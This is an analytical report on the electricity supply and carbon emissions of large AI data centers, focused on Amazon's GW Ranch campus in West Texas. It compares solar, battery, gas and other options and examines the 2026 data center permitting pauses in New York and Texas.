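The batteries have to power the data center through the night. S&P Global sizes them for the day of the year with the lowest average sunshine. Scaled up from the 627-megawatt data center in its example, the design needs 1.44 gigawatts of batteries that can run for 10 hours, or 14.4 gigawatt-hours of storage.

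That still isn't enough for several cloudy days in a row, as S&P Global acknowledges. These spells largely determine what a reliable system costs, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), which modeled off-grid power across the continental United States. The paper compared a foggy site in northern California with a dry one in Colorado that gets almost the same annual sunshine. Power cost nearly three times as much at the California site because its worst five days were much darker.

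A shortage of land is a bigger obstacle to solar power at GW Ranch than a shortage of sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. At that rate, a 1 GW data center would need about 18,000 acres, and a 5 GW campus would need 90,000 acres, or 140 square miles. GW Ranch has a little over 8,000 acres. If Amazon covered the whole property with panels and put the data centers somewhere else, the panels would produce roughly half a gigawatt on average.

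West Texas has enough open land for a much larger solar farm. Pecos County alone covers more than 4,700 square miles. But Amazon or Pacifico would have to buy or lease most of the land they needed from other landowners, which could take time.

### The solar panels and batteries planned at GW Ranch

Pacifico Energy plans 750 megawatts of solar panels, which would average 213 megawatts if they ran at 28.4% of capacity. That is about a fifth of what a 1-gigawatt first phase needs and 4% of a 5-gigawatt load. The panels would avoid about 900,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

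Pacifico also plans batteries that could deliver 1.8 GW, but it has not said how much energy they would hold. Newkirk and colleagues describe four-hour batteries as the current commercial standard. Batteries of that kind would store 7.2 gigawatt-hours, as much as a 5 GW campus uses in 86 minutes, and two-hour batteries would store half as much. Neither could run the whole campus on their own, even briefly, because 1.8 GW is only 36% of the load.

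A solar-powered campus of this size would need about 72 gigawatt-hours of storage under S&P Global's method, ten times as much as the four-hour batteries would hold. The batteries at GW Ranch are probably meant to smooth out sudden changes in demand and keep the servers running when a turbine fails, not to store solar power. With only 0.75 GW of panels, a 5 GW campus would use all the solar power as it arrived and have none left to store. Pacifico Energy also included the same 1.8 GW of batteries in its original 2025 plan, which didn't mention solar panels.

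### What off-grid solar power costs

S&P Global estimates that solar power and batteries would cost $130 per megawatt-hour in West Texas, against $61 for a combined-cycle gas plant. Both figures are in 2028 dollars and exclude tax credits. The solar and battery system would cost $6.2 billion over 20 years and the gas plant $2.9 billion.

Neither design is reliable enough for a typical data center. The solar design would fall short during long cloudy spells. The gas design has only one unit, and S&P Global expects breakdowns and maintenance to stop it for about 788 hours a year. A developer would have to pay for backup in either case. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power with spare turbines costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, so reliable gas power may cost far more than $61.

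Newkirk and colleagues require their systems to meet a data center's full demand in at least 99% of hours. They estimate that solar power and batteries would cost $330 per megawatt-hour with standard equipment for a 131-megawatt data center in the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region that includes Pecos County. The estimate is in 2022 dollars, and equals around $370 today after general inflation.

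The cost falls to $270 in 2022 dollars, or around $305 today, if the whole site runs on direct current. Solar panels, batteries and computer chips all use direct current, but the grid uses alternating current, and converting between them wastes energy and requires expensive equipment. However, some of the safety equipment for a large direct-current site is not yet on the market.

Even the 99% standard allows almost 88 hours of outages a year, while Pacifico advertises availability above 99.99%, which allows less than an hour a year. Newkirk and colleagues find that the value of the extra computing alone doesn't justify paying for 99.9% reliability from solar power and batteries anywhere in the country. A company training AI models could pause its work during a rare outage, but one running websites for hospitals or banks might find 88 hours unacceptable.

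Storing energy for months rather than hours could lower the cost of an all-renewable system. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* describes a 1 GW data center that uses surplus solar power to make hydrogen, stores it in underground salt caverns and converts it back into electricity when sunshine is scarce. The design saves $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone, or about $125 per megawatt-hour the data center uses. The saving is large mostly because batteries are an expensive way to cover long periods with little sun. The paper suggests data centers could become an early market for the hydrogen equipment, so a developer in a hurry could not count on it yet.

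Federal policy has made solar power more expensive to build. Under the July 2025 tax law, a new solar or wind farm can claim the main federal tax credits only if construction started by July 4, 2026, or it begins operating by the end of 2027. Batteries can still qualify, subject to limits on Chinese components. In S&P Global's example, a 30% credit on the batteries would save about $570 million, or 12% of the total construction cost.

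The Trump administration has also slowed federal approvals for wind and solar farms. The slowdown matters less in West Texas, where most land is private. Solar farms also don't need air permits.

### Using solar power for most of the electricity

A data center could avoid much of the cost of reliable solar power by keeping some gas generators for periods of little sunlight. In *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, Reinhardt (2025) recommends getting 90% of the electricity from solar power and 10% from gas. A 500-megawatt data center would need 19.7 square miles of solar farms, nearly the area of Manhattan, but its gas generators would fit on 0.04 square miles.

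At GW Ranch, that mix would cut emissions from about 22 million metric tons a year to 2.2 million at full size. The turbines would run much less often than in an all-gas plant, but the site would still need nearly as many of them, because they might have to supply all the power after several cloudy days.

This design comes from a 2024 study by researchers at the payments company Stripe and two energy companies, Paces and Scale Microgrids. Axios (2025) reported that the study found large off-grid solar projects would be cheaper and faster than the alternatives. Reinhardt, who favors the idea and works on software for such systems, says solar power and batteries cost slightly more than gas turbines. Scale Microgrids develops this kind of project, which is another reason to treat the most favorable figures with caution.

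A smaller change would be to install enough solar panels to match the campus's demand at peak output and run the gas turbines only for the rest. At GW Ranch, 5 GW of panels would average 1.4 GW and supply 28% of the electricity without storage. That would avoid about 6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or slightly less if the turbines ran less efficiently at part load. The panels would need about 21,000 acres.

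This first share of solar power is also far cheaper than the last. If S&P Global's figure for construction cost is spread over 20 years at 7% interest, solar power costs about $42 per megawatt-hour, plus upkeep. A turbine with 40% efficiency burns about $34 of gas per megawatt-hour when gas costs $4 per million Btu. Replacing some of the gas in the daytime would therefore cost perhaps $20 to $40 per metric ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Switching from a combined-cycle plant to S&P Global's full solar and battery system would cost about $170 a ton.

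S&P Global also suggests combining a smaller gas turbine with substantial solar power and storage. Some researchers add wind, which often blows at night. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) models a West Texas site with 600 megawatts of solar panels, 400 megawatts of wind turbines, five gas turbines, and fuel cells, which produce electricity from a chemical reaction. The model counts each megawatt-hour of the data center's unmet demand as a $1 million loss, so reliability far outweighs fuel savings.

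### Which source of power would arrive first

Newkirk and colleagues assume that a solar farm with batteries takes 24 months to build and that a gas plant takes 40 to 42 months, or about four years including the wait for turbines. In their model, connecting to the grid takes two and a half to five years, depending on the state. These differences matter because AI companies lose a lot of money while they wait for power.

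The researchers value an hour of work by one high-end GPU at $2.40, its rental price. For 100,000 GPUs with a peak demand of 131 megawatts, that comes to about $1,800 per megawatt-hour of electricity. A year's delay would then cost as much as paying an extra $200 per megawatt-hour for nine years. When the researchers include the cost of waiting, solar power with direct-current equipment is the cheapest choice in 85% of the locations they studied. If a gas plant takes only three years, solar is still cheapest in 55% of locations and gas in 35%.

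The method probably overstates the cost of delay. A company that knows its power will be late can postpone buying chips or use them at another site. It then loses the profit on the computing rather than the full rental price. This could change the result in many places, because in the median location solar power beats a grid connection only if an hour of GPU time is worth more than $1.61.

The study's assumptions about gas, on the other hand, are fairly generous. It assumes that turbines arrive within three years, the fastest delivery any manufacturer had reported. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy had orders for 69 GW of gas turbines at the end of June and had shipped 6 GW in the previous three months. Filling those orders at that pace would take almost three years, which fits the company's own estimate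 of three years or more for a new order.

GE Vernova is even busier, with a backlog of 116 GW in July and reservations being taken for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). By November it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW under contract, at an average price per kilowatt almost 50% higher than in 2025, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), on the Russian technology site ServerNews. These price increases also reduce gas's cost advantage over solar power.

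The gas turbine shortage could last a long time. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding production, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But Siemens Energy thinks high demand could continue through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

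Smaller gas turbines usually take one to four years to deploy, while the most efficient large models take five to seven, according to Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*. The smaller turbines burn 30% to 50% more gas per megawatt-hour.

| Source of power | Approximate wait for a new project | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm with batteries | 2 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
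| Smaller gas turbines | 1 to 4 years | Power 107 |
| Complete gas plant, if turbines arrive within 3 years | About 4 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Delivery of large gas turbines | 3 to 7 years | Penrod; Power 107 |
| Connection to the Texas grid | 3 to 7 years | Newkirk and colleagues; Power 107 |
| Small nuclear reactors | Around 2030 or later | The IEA |

Pacifico said in January that it had secured turbines for GW Ranch, so the project avoids these waits. The company expects first power in the first half of 2027. A solar farm started when Amazon filed its building plans in August 2026 would not have been ready until about August 2028. Amazon is therefore probably right that gas is faster for the first phase, though mainly because Pacifico ordered turbines early. A solar farm started in August 2025, when Pacifico applied for its air permit, could have been ready only a few months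 after the gas plant.

The later phases, however, leave enough time to build a large solar farm first, because Pacifico originally promised 5 GW in 2030. It is unclear whether "turbines secured" covers all 35 machines or only those for the first phase. If Pacifico has firm orders for all of them, canceling some could be expensive, but it could also resell them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reports that a secondary market is emerging for turbines from failed projects.

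A solar farm large enough to supply all 5 GW would probably take longer than 24 months to build, though. It would need about 21 GW of panels, a large share of what developers install nationwide in a year. Amazon could avoid building so much at once by adding solar with each phase.

Gas projects can run late too. SemiAnalysis reports that pipeline delays have affected Project Jupiter, a large data center development for Oracle, and that labor shortages are worsening across the industry. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) adds that local opposition and doubts about reliability are making large off-grid projects harder to build. A solar-powered campus could face some of the same problems, especially if it needed land from many neighbors.

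### Nuclear and geothermal power

Nuclear and geothermal plants run day and night, so a data center using them would need far less storage than one using solar power. The plants also need much less land. Their main drawback is that they may not be available soon enough. Newkirk and colleagues cite an earlier study of off-grid solar power for data centers, which concluded that suppliers of small reactors and advanced geothermal equipment were unlikely to be ready in time for near-term AI demand.

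Existing nuclear plants avoid that wait, and technology companies will pay for their output, as Amazon has agreed to do with Comanche Peak in Texas. But buying power from a plant that already runs at full output adds no clean electricity, and the same is true of existing wind and solar farms. Bringing retired reactors back into service adds clean power, but few are left to restart.

New reactors or geothermal wells could still supply data centers in the 2030s, which is a reason not to commit a site to gas for 30 years. The original plan for GW Ranch allowed for new technologies once they become commercially viable, but neither Pacifico nor Amazon has promised to replace any turbines with them.

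### Using less power when the grid is strained

A data center might not need its own power plant if it could use less electricity when demand on the grid is highest. Grid operators have to plan for those peaks, which occur for a few hours a year, usually during extreme heat or cold. At other times, many power plants and lines have spare capacity. A data center that promises to cut its demand during the peaks could connect before the utility builds everything needed to serve it at full power all year.

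Operators can reduce the power a data center draws from the grid by delaying work that isn't urgent, moving it to another site, or switching to batteries or generators. In a May 2025 trial in Phoenix, Varun Sivaram's company EmeraldAI reduced the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. Its software slowed flexible jobs and protected those that customers needed quickly.

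That demonstration was useful but tiny. The whole group of GPUs would use only about 0.3 megawatts at the demand Newkirk and colleagues assume for each one. A large campus would have to make cuts hundreds or thousands of times bigger every time the grid operator asked. Some work, such as answering users' questions, is hard to delay.

Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing US grid could supply 76 GW of new demand if those customers cut their annual use by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. The estimate covers only whether there is enough generation, so some data centers would still have to wait for new power lines.

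Sivaram launched his alliance for flexible data centers in September 2026. Amazon is not a member, and Harder reports that a spokesperson did not comment on whether it might join. GW Ranch would suit this approach well if it connected to the grid. Running its turbines at 5 GW for only 22 hours a year would emit about 55,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 22 million if they ran constantly.

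However, the campus would also cause emissions at other power plants. Flexible use helps a data center connect sooner, but its emissions still depend on the plants that supply its electricity. To get most of the climate benefit, Amazon would have to pay for enough new wind, solar and storage on the Texas grid to meet the campus's added demand. This would be easier than building everything on one ranch, because wind and solar farms in different parts of the state can make up for drops in one another's output.

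### Data centers that already use clean power

Apple's data centers are among the best-known large facilities that run on renewable energy in the accounting sense. They used more than 2.5 TWh in 2024, about a seventeenth of what GW Ranch would use in a year at 5 GW. But Reinhardt points out that they are connected to the grid and get their renewable energy from projects elsewhere. Apple therefore doesn't have to run its servers on local solar power alone.

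Moro Hub, a Dubai company, has announced a Green Data Center that comes closer, since the plans include solar power and batteries. Little public information is available about how it operates, so it is hard to know how much of its electricity comes from either. In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data center that ran on his proposed mix of off-grid solar power, batteries and a little gas.

Smaller off-grid solar systems have started operating. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes one that the cloud computing company Crusoe developed with Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, and Erthos, a solar company. It is meant to show that off-grid solar can supply smaller data centers. Nobody has yet done this for a 1 GW campus, let alone a 5 GW one, and Amazon would take a real risk by going first. But GW Ranch would also be Amazon's first off-grid gas campus,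 and a developer could reduce the risk of using solar by starting with a modest share and keeping the turbines as backup.

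## Whether halting data center construction would cut emissions

Halting data center construction would cut emissions if developers abandoned the blocked projects. If they built the same data centers elsewhere, much of the reduction would disappear, and in some cases emissions would rise. New York and Texas both paused approvals in 2026, but neither state stopped GW Ranch. The Texas pause on grid connections gave developers another reason to build their own gas plants.

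### The pauses in New York and Texas

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered one pause, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered two.

| | New York permits | Texas grid connections | Texas environmental permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 14, 2026 | August 3, 2026 | September 21, 2026 |
| Legal form | Executive order, based on the state's environmental review law | Governor's letter to the utility regulator and grid operator | Governor's letter to TCEQ |
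| Size threshold | 50 megawatts | None announced | None reported |
| Main exemptions | Manufacturing, medical care, education and research | Projects that supply their own power | None reported |
| End | When a state study is complete | When an audit is complete | November 13, 2026 |
| Status in early December | Apparently in force | Apparently in force | Over |

Hochul's order stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits to large data centers until another agency has studied the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline. By February 12, 2027, the agency doing the study must also publish a proposal on connecting large users to the grid,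 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

The order covers new data centers and expansions, but not projects whose applications the state had already accepted as complete. It doesn't affect local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4. It would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hughes reported in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026) that the bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision in early September. It is unclear whether she has acted since.

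In Texas, requests to connect to the grid total more than 474 GW, over five times the grid's record peak demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90% of that is for data centers. Many requests are duplicates or speculative, and Argus Media reports that officials have struggled to tell which are real. Governor Abbott told the state's Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center waiting for a connection before letting any proceed.

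The audit collects information from developers on tax breaks, water, noise, ownership, and whether they will generate their own power and with what type of generation. Judging from the governor's announcement, it does not cover how much carbon dioxide that generation would emit.

Reports differ on how far the connection pause reaches. TechSpot says it doesn't cover places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. The Texas Tribune reports that Abbott said it was statewide because the commission's authority extends beyond ERCOT. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centers could face delays, but many other projects aren't covered.

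In September, Abbott went further and ordered TCEQ to stop approving environmental permits for data center projects. That could delay a new off-grid gas plant, which needs an air permit but no grid connection. But the order lasted less than eight weeks, and TCEQ didn't apply it consistently. In October, Public Citizen and the research group FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits were still going through. TCEQ then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

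The permit pause ended when Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that 93% of 465 projects had responded. ERCOT plans to deliver its full findings on December 10, and the commission is due to discuss them a week later.

### What the Texas pauses mean for GW Ranch

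Neither Texas pause appears to have stopped work at GW Ranch. The plant got its air permit in January, before Abbott's September order to TCEQ, and its first phase doesn't need the grid. The order could have delayed any other environmental permit the site still lacked, such as one for stormwater runoff during construction, but there seem to be no reports that it did.

The connection pause could increase the plant's emissions. Amazon says it will move the campus to grid power when it can get a connection, so a longer wait would keep the campus running entirely on gas for more years.

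Other developers face a similar incentive. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw advised clients affected by the Texas audit to consider on-site generation. According to Techstrong.it, developers that generate their own power can continue their projects, and large AI companies often generate theirs with gas. An article from the American College of Environmental Lawyers calls it ironic that attempts to control large grid users have pushed them off the grid.

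### Other halts and the November elections

There seems to be no complete count of local halts. Garman wrote that more than 100 were under consideration, but that figure includes proposals that may fail. Commissioners in Hill County, near Dallas, approved a pause in May after hours of testimony against data centers. One commissioner said developers were "coming faster than we can keep up with," according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

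Statewide moratoriums have been harder to pass. By July, legislators had proposed them in at least a dozen states but had made little progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

The main federal proposal, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, would halt construction nationwide, with no fixed end date, until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which gives the bill's supporters a better chance of a hearing. The bill is still unlikely to become law while President Trump, who wants to speed up construction, can veto it. Many Democrats have also welcomed data centers, and the Senate has already blocked a much milder bill on grid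 connection costs.

The elections changed more in Texas, where Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data center approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. The legislature meets in January, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the Public Utility Commission to ask it for more authority over data centers. Until Hinojosa takes office, TCEQ can continue issuing permits under its normal process.

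Polls are a poor guide to whether voters want a national halt. Gallup found that most Democrats and Republicans oppose data centers in their own areas, but someone could oppose a data center nearby and be happy for it to be built in another state.

### How a halt could cut emissions

Supporters of a moratorium expect it to prevent some gas plants from being built. This would be the largest and most lasting benefit, because preventing a plant that would have run for 30 years avoids far more emissions than briefly delaying it. A halt could also keep old coal and gas plants from running more, or staying open longer, to serve data centers on the grid.

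Delaying a data center would reduce its total emissions only if its gas plant still closed on the original date, or if the developer used the extra time to switch to cleaner power. If a 1 GW data center and its gas plant opened a year late, they would emit about 4.4 million metric tons less in that year. But if the plant then ran for its full 30 years, it would emit the same total by the time it closed, a year later than planned.

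Delays can also end projects. A contract may let one side withdraw if power isn't available by a certain date. After Abbott's August order, the law firms Seyfarth Shaw and Troutman Pepper Locke told companies involved in Texas projects to check their termination clauses. A pause of only a few months could therefore have a permanent effect if it makes lenders or customers withdraw.

Another argument is that governments need time to write rules before developers build. NY Renews (2026), a coalition of climate and community groups, welcomed New York's bill because it sees data centers as a source of air pollution, heavy water use, job losses and higher bills. Waiting makes sense if strong rules are likely, because requiring clean power is much easier before a company has paid for its turbines. If the study leads to weak rules or none, New York will mostly have postponed the emissions.

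A halt could also push companies toward clean power, but only if it favored clean projects. New York's pause ends when a study is complete, and the Texas connection pause ends after an audit. Neither ends sooner for a developer that chooses solar over gas. In Texas, a developer can avoid the connection pause by supplying its own power, whether from a gas plant or a solar farm.

### What happens if the data center moves

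The main argument against a state or local halt is that construction will move elsewhere, because companies have many sites to choose from. Developers had requested nearly 12 GW of grid connections in New York as of May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is less than 3% of the data center requests in Texas. By comparison, all US data centers used an average of only 22 GW in 2024. Even if nine-tenths of the Texas requests are speculative, Texas would have room for every project blocked in New York.

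The effect of moving a data center on emissions depends on where its power comes from. Suppose a state blocks a 1 GW data center that would have run on its own gas plant, emitting 0.5 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The data center would have used 8.76 TWh a year and emitted about 4.4 million metric tons. If the company moved it to a grid that emits 0.37 metric tons per megawatt-hour, close to the national average, it would emit about 3.2 million metric tons a year.

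| What happens to the blocked data center | Million metric tons a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner builds it elsewhere with the same kind of gas plant | 4.4 | None |
| It moves to a grid emitting 0.37 metric tons per megawatt-hour | 3.2 | Down 1.1 |
| It moves to a region where coal plants supply all the extra power | 8.8 | Up 4.4 |
| Its owner cancels it | 0 | Down 4.4 |

Moving the data center to the average grid would save about 1.1 million metric tons, roughly a quarter of what canceling it would save. (Subtracting the rounded totals gives 1.2 million.) If developers moved half of the blocked projects like this one to such a grid and canceled the rest, the halt would save an average of about 2.8 million metric tons per project.

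The 0.37 figure may be too favorable to relocation, because it averages the whole grid, and Carter and colleagues expect existing coal and gas plants to supply most of the extra electricity in 2030. The coal case in the table is extreme, but a mix of gas and coal could easily emit more than 0.37 metric tons per megawatt-hour and cancel most of the 1.1 million metric tons saved.

The Texas connection pause could raise emissions by pushing developers from the grid to on-site gas. Suppose it blocks ten data centers of 1 GW each that would have used a grid emitting 0.37 metric tons per megawatt-hour. Developers cancel two and build the other eight with on-site gas. The cancellations save about 6.5 million metric tons a year, but using gas instead of the grid adds 9.1 million at the other eight, so emissions rise by 2.6 million. If developers cancel three instead, emissions fall by about 1.8 million.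 Emissions would stay the same if developers canceled about 26% of the data centers. That share would be lower if each megawatt-hour of new demand caused more emissions than the grid average.

A national moratorium would stop companies from moving projects to other states, but they could still build abroad. Some would have trouble doing so quickly because power and suitable sites are also scarce in many other countries. Chips that an American company can't install at home could go to a data center overseas, where the electricity might be cleaner or dirtier. A national halt would cut world emissions by the full amount only if companies did less computing instead of moving it abroad.

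### Jobs, taxes and clean energy contracts

Data center companies say a long halt would put jobs and investment at risk. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said billions of dollars in investment and "hundreds of thousands of jobs" were at stake in Texas. His group supported Abbott's audit but wanted it done quickly. In New York, Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reported $10 billion in stalled development, less than the $16 billion cost of a single data center in Saline Township, Michigan.

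These losses are real for a town that was counting on a project, as Governor Mills argued in Maine, but they are often smaller than developers suggest. Most data center jobs are in construction and end when the buildings are finished, and many local governments give up a large share of the taxes. The Gilmer Mirror carried a report that Texas cities and counties were forgoing $1 billion in local taxes in exchange for minimal job guarantees.

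Opponents of a moratorium can't argue that halting a project would both eliminate its jobs and merely move its emissions elsewhere. If a data center moves to another state, its jobs and tax payments move too, so the country loses few of them. The argument about jobs is strongest if the developer cancels the project, but then all of its emissions are avoided as well.

A more serious climate objection is that halting construction could also end clean energy contracts. Suppose the owner of the 1 GW data center had agreed to buy 8.76 TWh a year from new wind and solar farms that nobody else would have paid for. If the farms replaced gas power emitting 0.4 metric tons per megawatt-hour, they would avoid about 3.5 million metric tons a year. Canceling both the data center and the farms would then cut emissions by only 0.9 million metric tons a year, instead of the 4.4 million from canceling the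 data center alone.

In practice, the loss would probably be smaller. Another customer might buy the power, especially if data centers were no longer competing for it. Some companies also rely on existing wind farms or cheap certificates, and losing those purchases would make little difference. But halting data centers with strong commitments to new clean power could do almost nothing to cut emissions.

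### Whether blocked projects have moved

Nobody seems to have systematically tracked what happened to blocked data centers. Counts such as the 75 facilities that opponents blocked or delayed in early 2026 combine projects that will never go ahead with others that may resume within months. These counts help gauge the strength of the opposition but not the carbon dioxide emissions it prevented.

The Saline Township data center went ahead on its original site after the developer sued. After Hood County turned down its Fort Spunky project, Pacifico kept looking for sites, and by September it was meeting officials in Brewster County, more than 300 miles away, about another large data center. Developers often pursue several sites at once, so the new project may not be a replacement for the old one.

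Some local halts may block little. Before Seattle passed its moratorium, Amazon had already said it had no plans to build there.

In response to New York's order, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond advised companies in *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* to consider whether to change the locations of their facilities. This shows that relocation is a realistic option, but it doesn't show how many companies have chosen it. New York's pause is less than five months old, and a company that decided to move in July might not have announced a new site yet.

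This limited evidence does not justify assuming that developers cancel most projects blocked by a local halt rather than move them. Projects tied to a particular place, such as those that must be close to their users, are harder to move than data centers that train AI models. A campus like GW Ranch, which was planned in a remote area before it had a named customer, is probably among the easier ones to replace.

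### Narrower rules

A government that mainly wants to cut emissions could limit them directly and let construction continue. The table shows how three possible rules would affect a 1 GW data center with its own gas plant, assuming the developer complies and doesn't move the project elsewhere.

| Rule | Million metric tons a year | Avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.4 | None |
| At most 832 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour | 3.3 | 1.1 |
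| 1 GW of solar panels, with gas for the rest | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 90% clean power | 0.4 | 3.9 |

The 832-pound limit would in effect require a combined-cycle plant. It would cut emissions about as much as moving the data center to an average grid, and it would be fairly easy to enforce because regulators can measure fuel use. Requiring 1 GW of solar panels would cut them slightly more in a sunny place like West Texas.

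A 90% clean power rule would avoid almost nine-tenths of the emissions that cancellation would, while still allowing the data center to operate. It would also be much harder to meet, since nobody has yet run a data center of this size on 90% clean power. Some developers would build clean projects, while others would cancel theirs or move them out of the state.

New York's bill includes a milder clean power rule alongside its moratorium. New large data centers would have to use on-site renewable power as far as feasible, and both new and existing ones would face energy efficiency goals, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The feasible amount could be very small, because even in sunny West Texas a 50-megawatt data center would need around 900 acres of panels to run mainly on solar power, and New York gets less sun. A high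 target would be more practical if companies could use new wind and solar farms elsewhere on the same grid.

Texas has so far focused on costs. Abbott's June order on grid infrastructure, announced in *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), could protect other customers' bills, but it does not limit emissions. It may increase them if developers build off the grid to avoid the expense.

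Emissions limits would also need to cover every on-site plant, whatever its permit type. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that Texas has let some data centers, including OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, start with minor air permits, which get much less scrutiny than the major permit GW Ranch needed. A carbon limit attached only to major permits would not cover these plants, at least at first. It would also not affect GW Ranch unless the state applied it to plants that already have permits, or at least to turbines Pacifico has not yet installed.
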